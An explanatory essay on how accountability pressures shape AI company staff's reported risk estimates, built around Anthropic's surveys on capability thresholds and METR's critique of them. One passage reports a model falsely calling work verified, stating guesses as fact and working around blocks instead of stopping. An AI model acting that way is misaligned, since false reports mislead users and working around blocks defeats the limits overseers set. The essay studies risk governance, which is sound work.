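# How audience, timing and anonymity affect the risk estimates that AI company staff report

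## What a company's risk estimate is and how staff judgments enter it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish assessments of how dangerous those models are. A system card accompanies a single model and describes its tests and safety findings. A periodic risk report covers all of a developer's models and their safeguards, and ends with a rating of the catastrophic risk the models pose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

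Companies usually give these ratings in words. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it gave a rating of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

A company's published risk rating depends on staff judgment as well as test results. Someone looks at the results, considers what they mean outside the test, and forms a belief about the risk. Someone else asks for that belief, and a third person summarizes the answers in a sentence. The held estimate is the probability or rating a person privately believes, and the reported estimate is the one they give when asked. A published rating can draw only on reported estimates.

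### From an engineer's belief to a published word

A hypothetical engineer has worked with a new model for weeks and privately thinks there is a 3% chance that it will cause a specified disaster within a year.

An engineer's belief about a model's risk starts with test results, which the engineer discusses with a few teammates. Ratings once depended more on tests, because a model that failed a task clearly could not do it. By August 2026 Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning they no longer registered gains in ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As tests saturate, ratings depend more on what people think.

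The company then asks staff for their estimates in a survey, an interview or a meeting. Anthropic, for example, has polled its staff on whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. Estimates from interviews can rest on very few people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the figure of a 10% speed-up in robotics research in the August 2026 risk report came from one interviewee. A yes-or-no survey question loses information because it records the engineer's 3% as a "no", the same answer as a colleague who believes 0.01%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the February rating for automated research and recommended that Anthropic give its staff surveys a bigger sample, different framing and finer response options. When asked for an estimate, the engineer also starts to wonder who will read it,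 and may say "one percent, maybe" instead of 3%.

Anthropic's internal experts carry out the assessment and draft the report, so they have to combine the judgments they hear. Suppose nine people answer 0.1% and one answers 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 1.1%, about eleven times as high. A drafter could truthfully write that staff overwhelmingly saw little risk, but that would leave out the 10% answer, which matters most if it is right.

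Colleagues comment on the draft next, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft may already contain a rating, so a dissenter has to argue against a written text, which is more work and more conspicuous than giving a number. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to approve any deployment that depends on it, and an engineer who knows the procedure is aware of this from the start.

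The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision, the report and the internal comments afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create.

The last step is publication. Anthropic may redact material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, though at least 200 employees receive the full text. Wording can also soften at this stage. Directly beneath its February table of ratings, Anthropic wrote that risks were low for each of its priority threats, leaving out the "substantial uncertainty" about new weapons. Sometimes disagreements remain at publication. Anthropic's team released a pilot sabotage report in 2025 without resolving some disagreements with its two sets of reviewers, and said it preferred this to waiting for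 consensus.

Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. That does little to help the engineer in the example, who has a higher risk estimate but no breach to report.

### Three questions that sound alike

The question "How dangerous is it?" can mean at least three things. If the respondent answers in one sense and the asker interprets the answer in another, the resulting estimate is wrong even though nobody misreported anything.

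A company's risk estimate can mean the chance that the systems it now runs, with their current safeguards, cause a catastrophe. The February ratings are estimates of this risk. Anthropic divides it into the marginal risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and the absolute risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

A risk estimate can also be a judgment about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller risk case. This kind of estimate concerns what the model can do, and harm only indirectly. Anthropic treats the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation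 plausibly explains much of the doubling. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had not crossed this threshold, but held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

A company can change whether a model crosses a risk threshold by rewording the threshold, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give dangerous groups significant help but do not meet the new wording.

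Finally, the question can mean the chance that AI from any developer eventually causes a catastrophe, at any future date. That chance depends on models nobody has built yet and on what rivals and governments do. An employee can consistently believe that today's model carries a 0.01% risk, that it crosses no threshold, and that AI has a 15% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe. A journalist who quotes the 15% as the danger of the current product misreads the employee, as does a company that offers the 0.01% as reassurance about future AI.

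A much-quotable line from the August 2026 report needs this distinction. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". The context, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is the chance of enormous harm if and when AI can do nearly everything humans do to advance research. For the models it had at the time, Anthropic rated the automated-research risk "low", with less confidence than before. In symbols, the chance of an eventual catastrophe is

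P(catastrophe) = P(automation) × P(catastrophe | automation) + P(no automation) × P(catastrophe | no automation),

where the bar means "given". The missing consensus concerns P(catastrophe | automation). Colleagues who agree closely about the current model could still differ tenfold on that factor, and a rating of the current model would not reveal it.

### Why "low" is hard to check

Mowshowitz complains that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". The complaint is fair. Without such a definition, the risk can change while the label stays the same. In the April system card, Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can't tell how much higher. In August the company raised its misalignment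 rating to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that represents a doubling of the risk or a fiftyfold increase.

The word "low" could also refer to either of two judgments that risk managers try to keep separate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, distinguish risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which decides whether that much risk is acceptable under criteria set beforehand. An engineer may agree that the company should go ahead and still think the probability of harm is uncomfortably high, but cannot express both views on a one-word scale.

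Numerical risk estimates are easier to dispute than verbal ones. In August, Anthropic gave figures for one danger, a new biological weapon from a well-resourced group. It put the chance that a given group makes the attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5–20%. Multiplying these gives a range for each group from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. The report's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, exactly ten times as high, so Anthropic seems to have assumed about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low and asks how many groups there are. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and Anthropic still summarized biological risk as "low".

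A risk rating can be correct even if the company's report gives weak evidence for it. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers agreed that in February the risk from automated research was very low, but said they would probably have disagreed if they had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded them.

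### Honesty and calibration

When a reported estimate turns out wrong, people tend to suspect lying. There are four different explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Dishonesty is knowingly reporting something other than one's actual estimate, for instance to protect a launch or a bonus. Conformity is moving toward what the group or the boss appears to think, as when an engineer sees "very low" in a shared document and writes "very low". In self-deception, the person's actual estimate has shifted toward the convenient answer. An engineer who has spent a year on a model and owns shares in the company may sincerely read an ambiguous test as reassuring. In honest error, which needs no motive, the person reports what they believe but the belief is mistaken.

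So honesty is a match between the reported and the held estimate. Calibration is a match between estimates and the world: a calibrated person's 10% forecasts come true about 10% of the time. The total error splits accordingly:

reported − correct = (reported − held) + (held − correct),

where "correct" stands for the probability the evidence best supports. If the evidence supports 5%, and the engineer believes 3% and says 1%, the answer is four points too low, two from reporting and two from belief. Removing names from a survey might recover the first two points. It does nothing for the other two, because the engineer would give the same 3% in a private diary. The two errors can even cancel. An engineer who wrongly believes 8% and shades it to 5% hands in the right number, and candour would make that particular answer worse.

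*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that shows how large honest error can be among experts judging their own work. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

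These developers had no product launch to protect. According to their own records of how long each task took, AI slowed them down, yet they believed it had sped them up. They probably misjudged its effect because that depends on how long a task would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. Risk estimates have the same problem, since they also concern events the estimator has not seen.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is now out of date. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants withheld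 tasks they did not want to do without it.

Self-reported gains have risen much more than measured ones. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran from February to April, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, but says they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents reported a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

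This matters for risk ratings because one of Anthropic's tests for the automated-research threshold is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double that pace. An engineer who sincerely reports working three times as fast may be wrong about the speed, and may also be describing productivity rather than the progress the test concerns.

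### Accountability and how to design it

Accountability is a person's expectation that they may have to justify a judgment to someone who can reward or punish them. Employees who rate their employer's product face some accountability, whether or not anyone planned it. Whoever collects the estimates can change the form of this accountability in three ways.

One factor is the audience, which means everyone the respondent expects to see the answer, now or later. An answer given to a safety researcher in March can reach the chief executive in April and appear in a public report in May.

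Timing is another factor. Under pre-decisional accountability, people learn before they commit to a judgment that they must justify it. Under post-decisional accountability, they learn this after committing, and may then turn to defensive bolstering, which means collecting reasons for the position they have already taken.

The remaining choice is whether to attach names to the answers. An answer is anonymous if nobody can link it to the person who gave it, and confidential if someone can but promises not to reveal who gave it. Companies easily confuse the two. For example, a survey that omits names but records team and seniority is not anonymous for the only senior engineer on a team of six.

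Another factor is the basis on which people expect others to judge them. Process accountability means being judged on how one reasoned, and outcome accountability means being judged on whether one turned out right. Outcomes are a poor basis for judging estimates of catastrophic risk, because a year without a catastrophe does not refute the engineer's 3%, and after a catastrophe nobody will be rewarding accurate forecasts. Judging the process is more workable, but it requires people to write down their reasons, and in a small company colleagues can often tell from the reasons who wrote them.

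## What happened when Anthropic asked its staff about a capability threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed its AI R&D-4 capability threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not do this, and cited a survey of sixteen employees as its main evidence. Five of the sixteen had initially given answers suggesting that it could.

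Outsiders can examine this survey unusually closely, because Anthropic published the first answers as well as the final count and showed METR the questionnaire.

### Why the decision came to rest on a survey

Anthropic had previously relied on tests to rule the threshold out, which worked only as long as models failed them. A pass is weak evidence that a model has reached the threshold, because the job also involves working for weeks on vaguely defined problems, which the tests' short tasks don't measure.

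By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing its tests. In one test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and Anthropic treats a speed-up of more than 4 times as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, fell just short, at 3.95 times, when Anthropic re-ran the test on fixed hardware in June 2026. Opus 4.5 reached 16.45 times, Opus 4.6 30.75 times, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 60.81 times.

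Another test measures how much a model can speed up low-level code, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tooling was holding back abilities the model already had, and described its case that the model had not reached the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

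In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic had warned that confident conclusions about its thresholds were getting harder to reach. It had also promised a report on sabotage risks for every later model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on a difficult and subjective assessment. This lowered the stakes of the survey. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security it already had in place and a written case about the dangers of misaligned models, which it was already preparing.

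Anthropic's staff surveys about earlier models had concentrated on power users, the people who used the models most heavily. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It reasoned that power users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but conceded that someone who has barely used a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it.

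The change of respondents probably affected the answers. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Anthropic noted that these figures were more modest than those from earlier surveys of heavy users. Because reported gains fell even though the model had improved, comparisons between Anthropic's surveys need to account for who responded.

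### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In the entry-level replacement question, Anthropic asked each person whether there was a more than 50% chance that improvements in scaffolding and tooling could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4). Respondents can misread what counts as a drop-in replacement, how much improvement to assume, and whether to answer for their own specialty or for research in general.

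Eleven people said replacement was unlikely even with three months of improvements. Three thought it was likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic had not set in advance how many yeses would indicate that a model had crossed the threshold. It wrote that it would broadly expect such a model to get "many affirmative responses" from most or all parts of the company. Anthropic therefore had to decide, after seeing the responses, whether five yeses out of sixteen counted as many.

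Anthropic contacted all five directly because, it said, several had contradicted themselves. Some had answered that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some had reported very small gains from using it. Neither answer fits the belief that the model could soon replace a colleague. After the conversations, Anthropic reported that all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

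In its summary of results, the company then wrote that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become a replacement within three months. The original split appeared later, in the details. In the *Risk Report* of the same month, Anthropic shortened the result again: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The table containing that sentence doesn't mention the five. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because of the model's limited capabilities, and the survey was its main evidence for those limits.

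The sentence was also wrong about one person. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered that the threshold was unmet. Anthropic explained that this respondent "was clearly answering something different", but even if so, the respondent had not answered the question about the threshold. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could have accurately written that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

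METR also noticed that the questionnaire referred to "modest" improvements in scaffolding, while the *Risk Report* left out "modest", which made the result sound stronger than it was. An employee could doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still think that large ones would be. According to the system card, some respondents did feel that Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling. The experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's score in the coding test gives that view some support.

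METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, and prepared an updated review that left them out.

### METR's objections to the questionnaire

The most detailed criticism of the survey is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). METR graded each objection as minor (very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion), significant (introducing meaningful uncertainty) or critical (likely to affect the conclusion), and found no critical issues.

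One significant problem was that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". For example, if all sixteen people ticked that box, their forms would look the same whether each of them privately put the chance at 0.1% or at 45%. The average of their private estimates could be anything from zero to just under 50%.

Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model lacked the capability to do a junior researcher's job. A 45% chance that the model has this capability would not mean a 45% chance of catastrophe, but it would support Anthropic's argument much less than near-certainty that the model lacks it. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. This is the easiest of METR's suggested changes to make, and probably the most useful.

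METR also raised what it called a minor issue with the wording around the question. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of safeguards it associated with the threshold, and opened by telling respondents that the survey was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question appeared in a table labeled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling respondents what a survey is for, but it thought it plausible that the title and opening made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule out the higher level. It also thought the table's label plausibly led them to understate the model's capabilities. It did not estimate the size of the effect. The label seems the more serious problem, because it gives respondents their employer's expected answer to the question.

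METR also doubted that the respondents were calibrated, and rated this as significant. It had in mind its own trial, in which developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed the best it could do with better tools. Anthropic had made that problem worse by surveying staff beyond its power users, although this fixed another problem. But if Anthropic's staff overrated AI as the developers in the trial had, the survey made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was, whereas the framing would make it look less capable.

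METR considered the number of respondents a minor issue. Suppose Anthropic had drawn its respondents at random from a large staff, and the fifteen direct answers are taken at face value. Even if 18% of the whole staff believed the model could be a replacement, the chance that all fifteen would think otherwise is 0.82¹⁵, or about 5%. So a result of zero can't exclude a sizeable minority. With 130 respondents, a result of zero would be just as unlikely if only about 2% of staff held that belief. Anthropic could survey that many people, since the website The State of AI mentions an internal poll of 130 of its research staff. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would not correct answers distorted by a leading label or a vague question.

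Two other significant objections would apply even if every answer were perfectly accurate. First, AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while humans still chose the direction of research. Progress could then accelerate enormously, even though an employee could truthfully answer that the model couldn't replace a researcher. Second, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for dangerous work in other fields, assuming that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was likely correct but wanted an argument for it.

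METR nevertheless accepted the "very low" rating on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of internal use, which METR considered meaningful evidence but not enough on their own. For future surveys, METR asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of what access each person had to the model and for how long. It also suggested tracking measures that don't depend on opinion, such as algorithmic efficiency (roughly how much computation a given level of performance requires) and spending on research inputs.

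### Checking only the worrying answers

Anthropic followed up by messaging the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, but none of the eleven whose answers implied a lower one. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It rated this a minor issue and had no reason to expect that these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them.

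Even a perfectly gentle conversation can distort the count, because it corrects mistakes in one direction only. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Of sixteen people, four truly believe that the model could do the job and twelve do not. The question is confusing, and 20% of each group misread it and tick the opposite answer. The expected number of yeses on the forms is

4 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.2 = 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6.

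The surveyor contacts everyone who ticked yes. An expected 2.4 of them had misread the question and correct their answers, which leaves 3.2 yeses. But an expected 0.8 people believe yes and ticked no by mistake, and nobody contacts them. If a quarter of the remaining yeses switch to no to avoid an argument, the count drops to 3.2 × 0.75 = 2.4. If the surveyor had contacted all sixteen people without pressuring them, the count would have been 4.

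In this example, the one-sided check is better than no check if nobody gives way, because 3.2 is closer to the truth than 5.6. If a quarter give way, the result is 1.6 too low, while the raw count was too high by the same amount. The low error is worse for a company that wants to know about danger.

Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6, in which nobody really believed that the model met the threshold, is quite plausible. If all sixteen employees believed it did not, and each had a 20% chance of misreading the question and answering yes, five or more would answer yes about one time in five. It is less plausible that four employees believed the model met the threshold and none of them was still counted as a yes after the follow-up. Under the example's assumptions, each of the four would have a 60% chance of still being counted, so the chance of losing all four is 0.4⁴, or about 1 in 40. For that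 outcome to be likely, the follow-up conversations would have had to be much more forceful than METR had reason to think.

By contrast, if only one employee were convinced, that person's yes would disappear 40% of the time. A lone dissenter is the person a risk assessor most needs to hear from, and Anthropic did have one respondent who never directly took back a worrying answer.

The surveyor can easily fix this by sending the same neutral message to everyone, or to a random few from each side, and publishing the counts from before and after. Anthropic's reason for following up also applies to people who answer no, since they can contradict themselves too. One respondent reported a productivity gain of 700%. If that person ticked "unlikely", it would have been just as reasonable to ask how the two answers fit together.

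### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey of eighteen people about Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model than Opus 4.6. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. If those were five different people, they made up 28% of the sample, compared with 31% in the first round of answers about Opus 4.6. The two samples are too small to support much of a conclusion, but getting a similar share of yeses for a much stronger model would make sense if many of the yeses in both surveys came from a confusing question.

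This time Anthropic reported the answers without questioning people about them. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would go down after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model. This is a better way to report a survey, because readers can see people's answers separately from the company's interpretation. The prediction has a weak basis, though. In February Anthropic had questioned only the people who answered yes, so the number of yeses could not have risen.

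The survey also mattered less than before because Anthropic had replaced the threshold with one concerning its whole research staff and the pace of AI progress. The question about replacing entry-level researchers only partly addresses the new threshold. A convincing no would show that a model can't replace the whole staff either, but a yes wouldn't show that it can. The question also doesn't directly address the pace of progress.

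Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the new threshold mainly because, in extensive daily use, the model did not seem close to substituting for the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. The company described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. It considered the judgment informed but admitted that the basis for it was "inherently difficult" to make legible to others. Staff opinions therefore still influenced the decision, but through one official's impressions of conversations. METR could criticize the wording of the February questionnaire, but outsiders cannot check the wording of these conversations or count how many employees disagreed.

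To assess the pace of progress, Anthropic also surveyed technical staff on how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean was about 4 times. Anthropic argued that this was far too little to double the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power to try ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a 40-fold gain would double it, then the power is about 0.19 and the reported 4-fold gain speeds up progress about 1.3 times. If respondents exaggerated their gains, Anthropic's argument would be stronger, because the true gain would be even further below the one required. The argument is weakest in its assumed link between output and progress, for which Anthropic gave no figure.

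Some employees had also claimed in the first weeks that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that its focus on positive claims "provides some selection bias". The same one-sidedness was present in February, but this time the company pointed it out itself. It did not describe a search for work that people had credited to themselves but the model had largely done.

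A similar caution applies to Anthropic's interviews about why its models had recently improved faster than the earlier trend. The researchers behind the advances confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. They were in the best position to know, but they were also, in effect, being asked how much of the credit was theirs.

### Decisions without a published staff survey

Anthropic's next two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company could rely on its conclusion about the stronger model. In June 2026 it had to make a new assessment for a model it released in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. METR had recommended a better survey a month earlier, but Anthropic reported no survey on entry-level replacement in the June card.

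Anthropic again gave the most weight to its experience of using the model every day, but supported this with a sample of 886 uses from ordinary work. In 41 of them, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. One user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report, and it described the result as "verified end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it.

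Records like these have an advantage over a questionnaire because they don't depend on what an employee is willing to tell the company. But Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts for problems and then chose which examples to print, partly for their severity. It gave no comparable error rate for junior human researchers, so it is hard to tell whether 41 in 886 is disqualifying. The records also cover only current failures, so they can't replace the old question, which, despite its faults, asked people to forecast what the model could become within three months.

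Anthropic still used staff estimates in the assessment, combining "direct productivity estimates" with data on usage and output in a set of internal measures. It keeps most of these measures confidential for competitive reasons and reported only its overall conclusion, that AI was speeding up its work but falling well short of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, but wanted more time and information to give a more confident answer.

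The margin had apparently narrowed by August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August *Risk Report* that AI was significantly speeding up its internal research, though it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. In the card for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again cited outside testing by METR as consistent with its own assessment.

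## Deciding who will hear the answer

Anthropic's employees knew who would read their answers about Claude Opus 4.6, and they could guess from the form what answer the company expected. Psychologists have studied the effects of such knowledge by asking everyone the same questions and varying who will hear the answers. People tend to move toward the audience's views when they know them, and to think harder when they don't.

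### Tetlock's audience experiments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known of these experiments in the 1980s. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarizes one from 1983, in which some participants expected to justify their political opinions to a person they knew to be liberal or conservative. They shifted their stated opinions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Participants who didn't know the person's views kept their own opinions but thought in more complex ways, and seemed to anticipate a critic's objections, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

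Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, capital punishment, a freeze on nuclear weapons and tuition at the University of California. The researchers told one group that nobody could trace their answers and that another institution would analyze them. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this partner, some heard that the partner was consistently liberal, and some that the partner was consistently conservative.

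About half of each group first wrote down their thoughts on the issues and then rated each policy on seven-point scales, for example from unfair to fair. (The others rated first, which changed the results.) Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A participant who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve death, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. The averages for people who wrote first were:

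| Expected audience | Opinion (7 = most liberal) | Complexity of thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Partner with unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| Liberal partner | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| Conservative partner | 4.37 | 1.76 |

Participants moved 0.69 points toward a liberal partner and 0.43 points toward a conservative one. Most already leaned liberal, which probably made them less willing to move right. Those with an unknown partner hardly changed their opinions, but their thoughts were significantly more complex than those of any other group in the table. Their average complexity score of about 2 was still well below the score for weighing two considerations against each other.

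Everyone who expected a conversation signed their name, while those who expected none used a code number. Comparing these groups therefore mixes the effect of an audience with the effect of being identifiable. But everyone in both the liberal and conservative conditions signed, so only the partner's politics can explain the 1.12-point difference between those two averages.

More complex thinking also isn't necessarily more accurate, and answers to a question about capital punishment can't be scored for accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, cite experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates. In other experiments they cite, it made people easier to distract with nearly useless information or easier to persuade with plausible but bad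 arguments. An engineer who tries to anticipate every objection may give weight to some that deserve none.

### Changed minds or changed answers

A company can find out what risk estimates its staff actually hold by asking them in front of someone else, but only if the first audience changed what staff said and not what they thought.

The 1989 experiment suggests that both happen. The researchers told participants that their written thoughts were confidential. Even so, people expecting a liberal partner wrote an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 among people who were accountable to nobody. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted statistically for these thoughts, the shift in opinions shrank but did not disappear. People who rated the policies before writing their thoughts showed no significant shift. The researchers concluded that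 participants were mostly trying to see the issue as their partner would, and took on some of the partner's view in the process.

That reading is plausible but not certain. Participants may have used the writing time to rehearse for the conversation by writing down what they planned to say. The 1983 result, in which opinions shifted without any extra complexity, looks more like a change in what people said.

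Tetlock described a way to tell whether people have changed their minds or only their answers in an interview with the journalist Julie Beck (2017), published as *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. In what he calls an elastic-band shift, people move toward the audience's view and snap back when the audience leaves. An engineer who says 1% in a launch meeting and 3% to a friend that evening has probably made such a shift. If the engineer says 1% both times, the meeting may have changed their mind, or they may have believed 1% all along. Tetlock added that some people move toward the social center of gravity without being aware of it, so asking them whether they felt pressure won't reliably show whether it affected their answer.

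### Audiences that improve judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's summary of Tetlock's findings, reported in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, accountability helps only if people learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, don't know the audience's views, and believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy.

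People who feel that an audience has no right to influence them may assert their views even more forcefully or stop trying, according to a passage from the review that Beck read back to Tetlock. Tetlock told her that people also need to respect the audience, and that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

A typical survey at an AI company meets some of these conditions. The chief executive is well informed and has a right to ask. But staff usually know what the chief executive thinks, and some will doubt that the company wants only accuracy from an estimate that could delay a release. A researcher on another team might be a better audience if they understand the tests and have never stated a view on the model.

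### Advertising staff and their departments

*Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) tested whether these findings hold for people at work. Brown recruited professional staff from several advertising agencies and simulated a meeting about draft advertisements. Participants first judged 12 ads privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether participants expected to have to justify their predictions.

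Accountability widened the differences between departments. When staff expected to have to justify themselves, those in research and account departments gave the data more weight, while those in creative departments gave it less. Staff leaned toward the style of decision their own superiors favored, since bosses in research and account departments like numbers and analysis, while those in creative departments like empathy and personal judgment. Brown calls this policy bolstering and warns that it can make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

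Accountability also did some good, since accountable participants sensibly relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative. But it made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not those predictions were accurate. If a company asks accountable staff how sure they are and gives confident answers more weight, it may just be favoring those who feel most watched.

Participants in this experiment fitted their answers to a department's habits and the people who enforce them, and nobody had to tell them which answer was preferred. In an AI company, a product manager and an alignment researcher can receive the same form from the same executive and still write their answers for different people.

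### The space shuttle estimates

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

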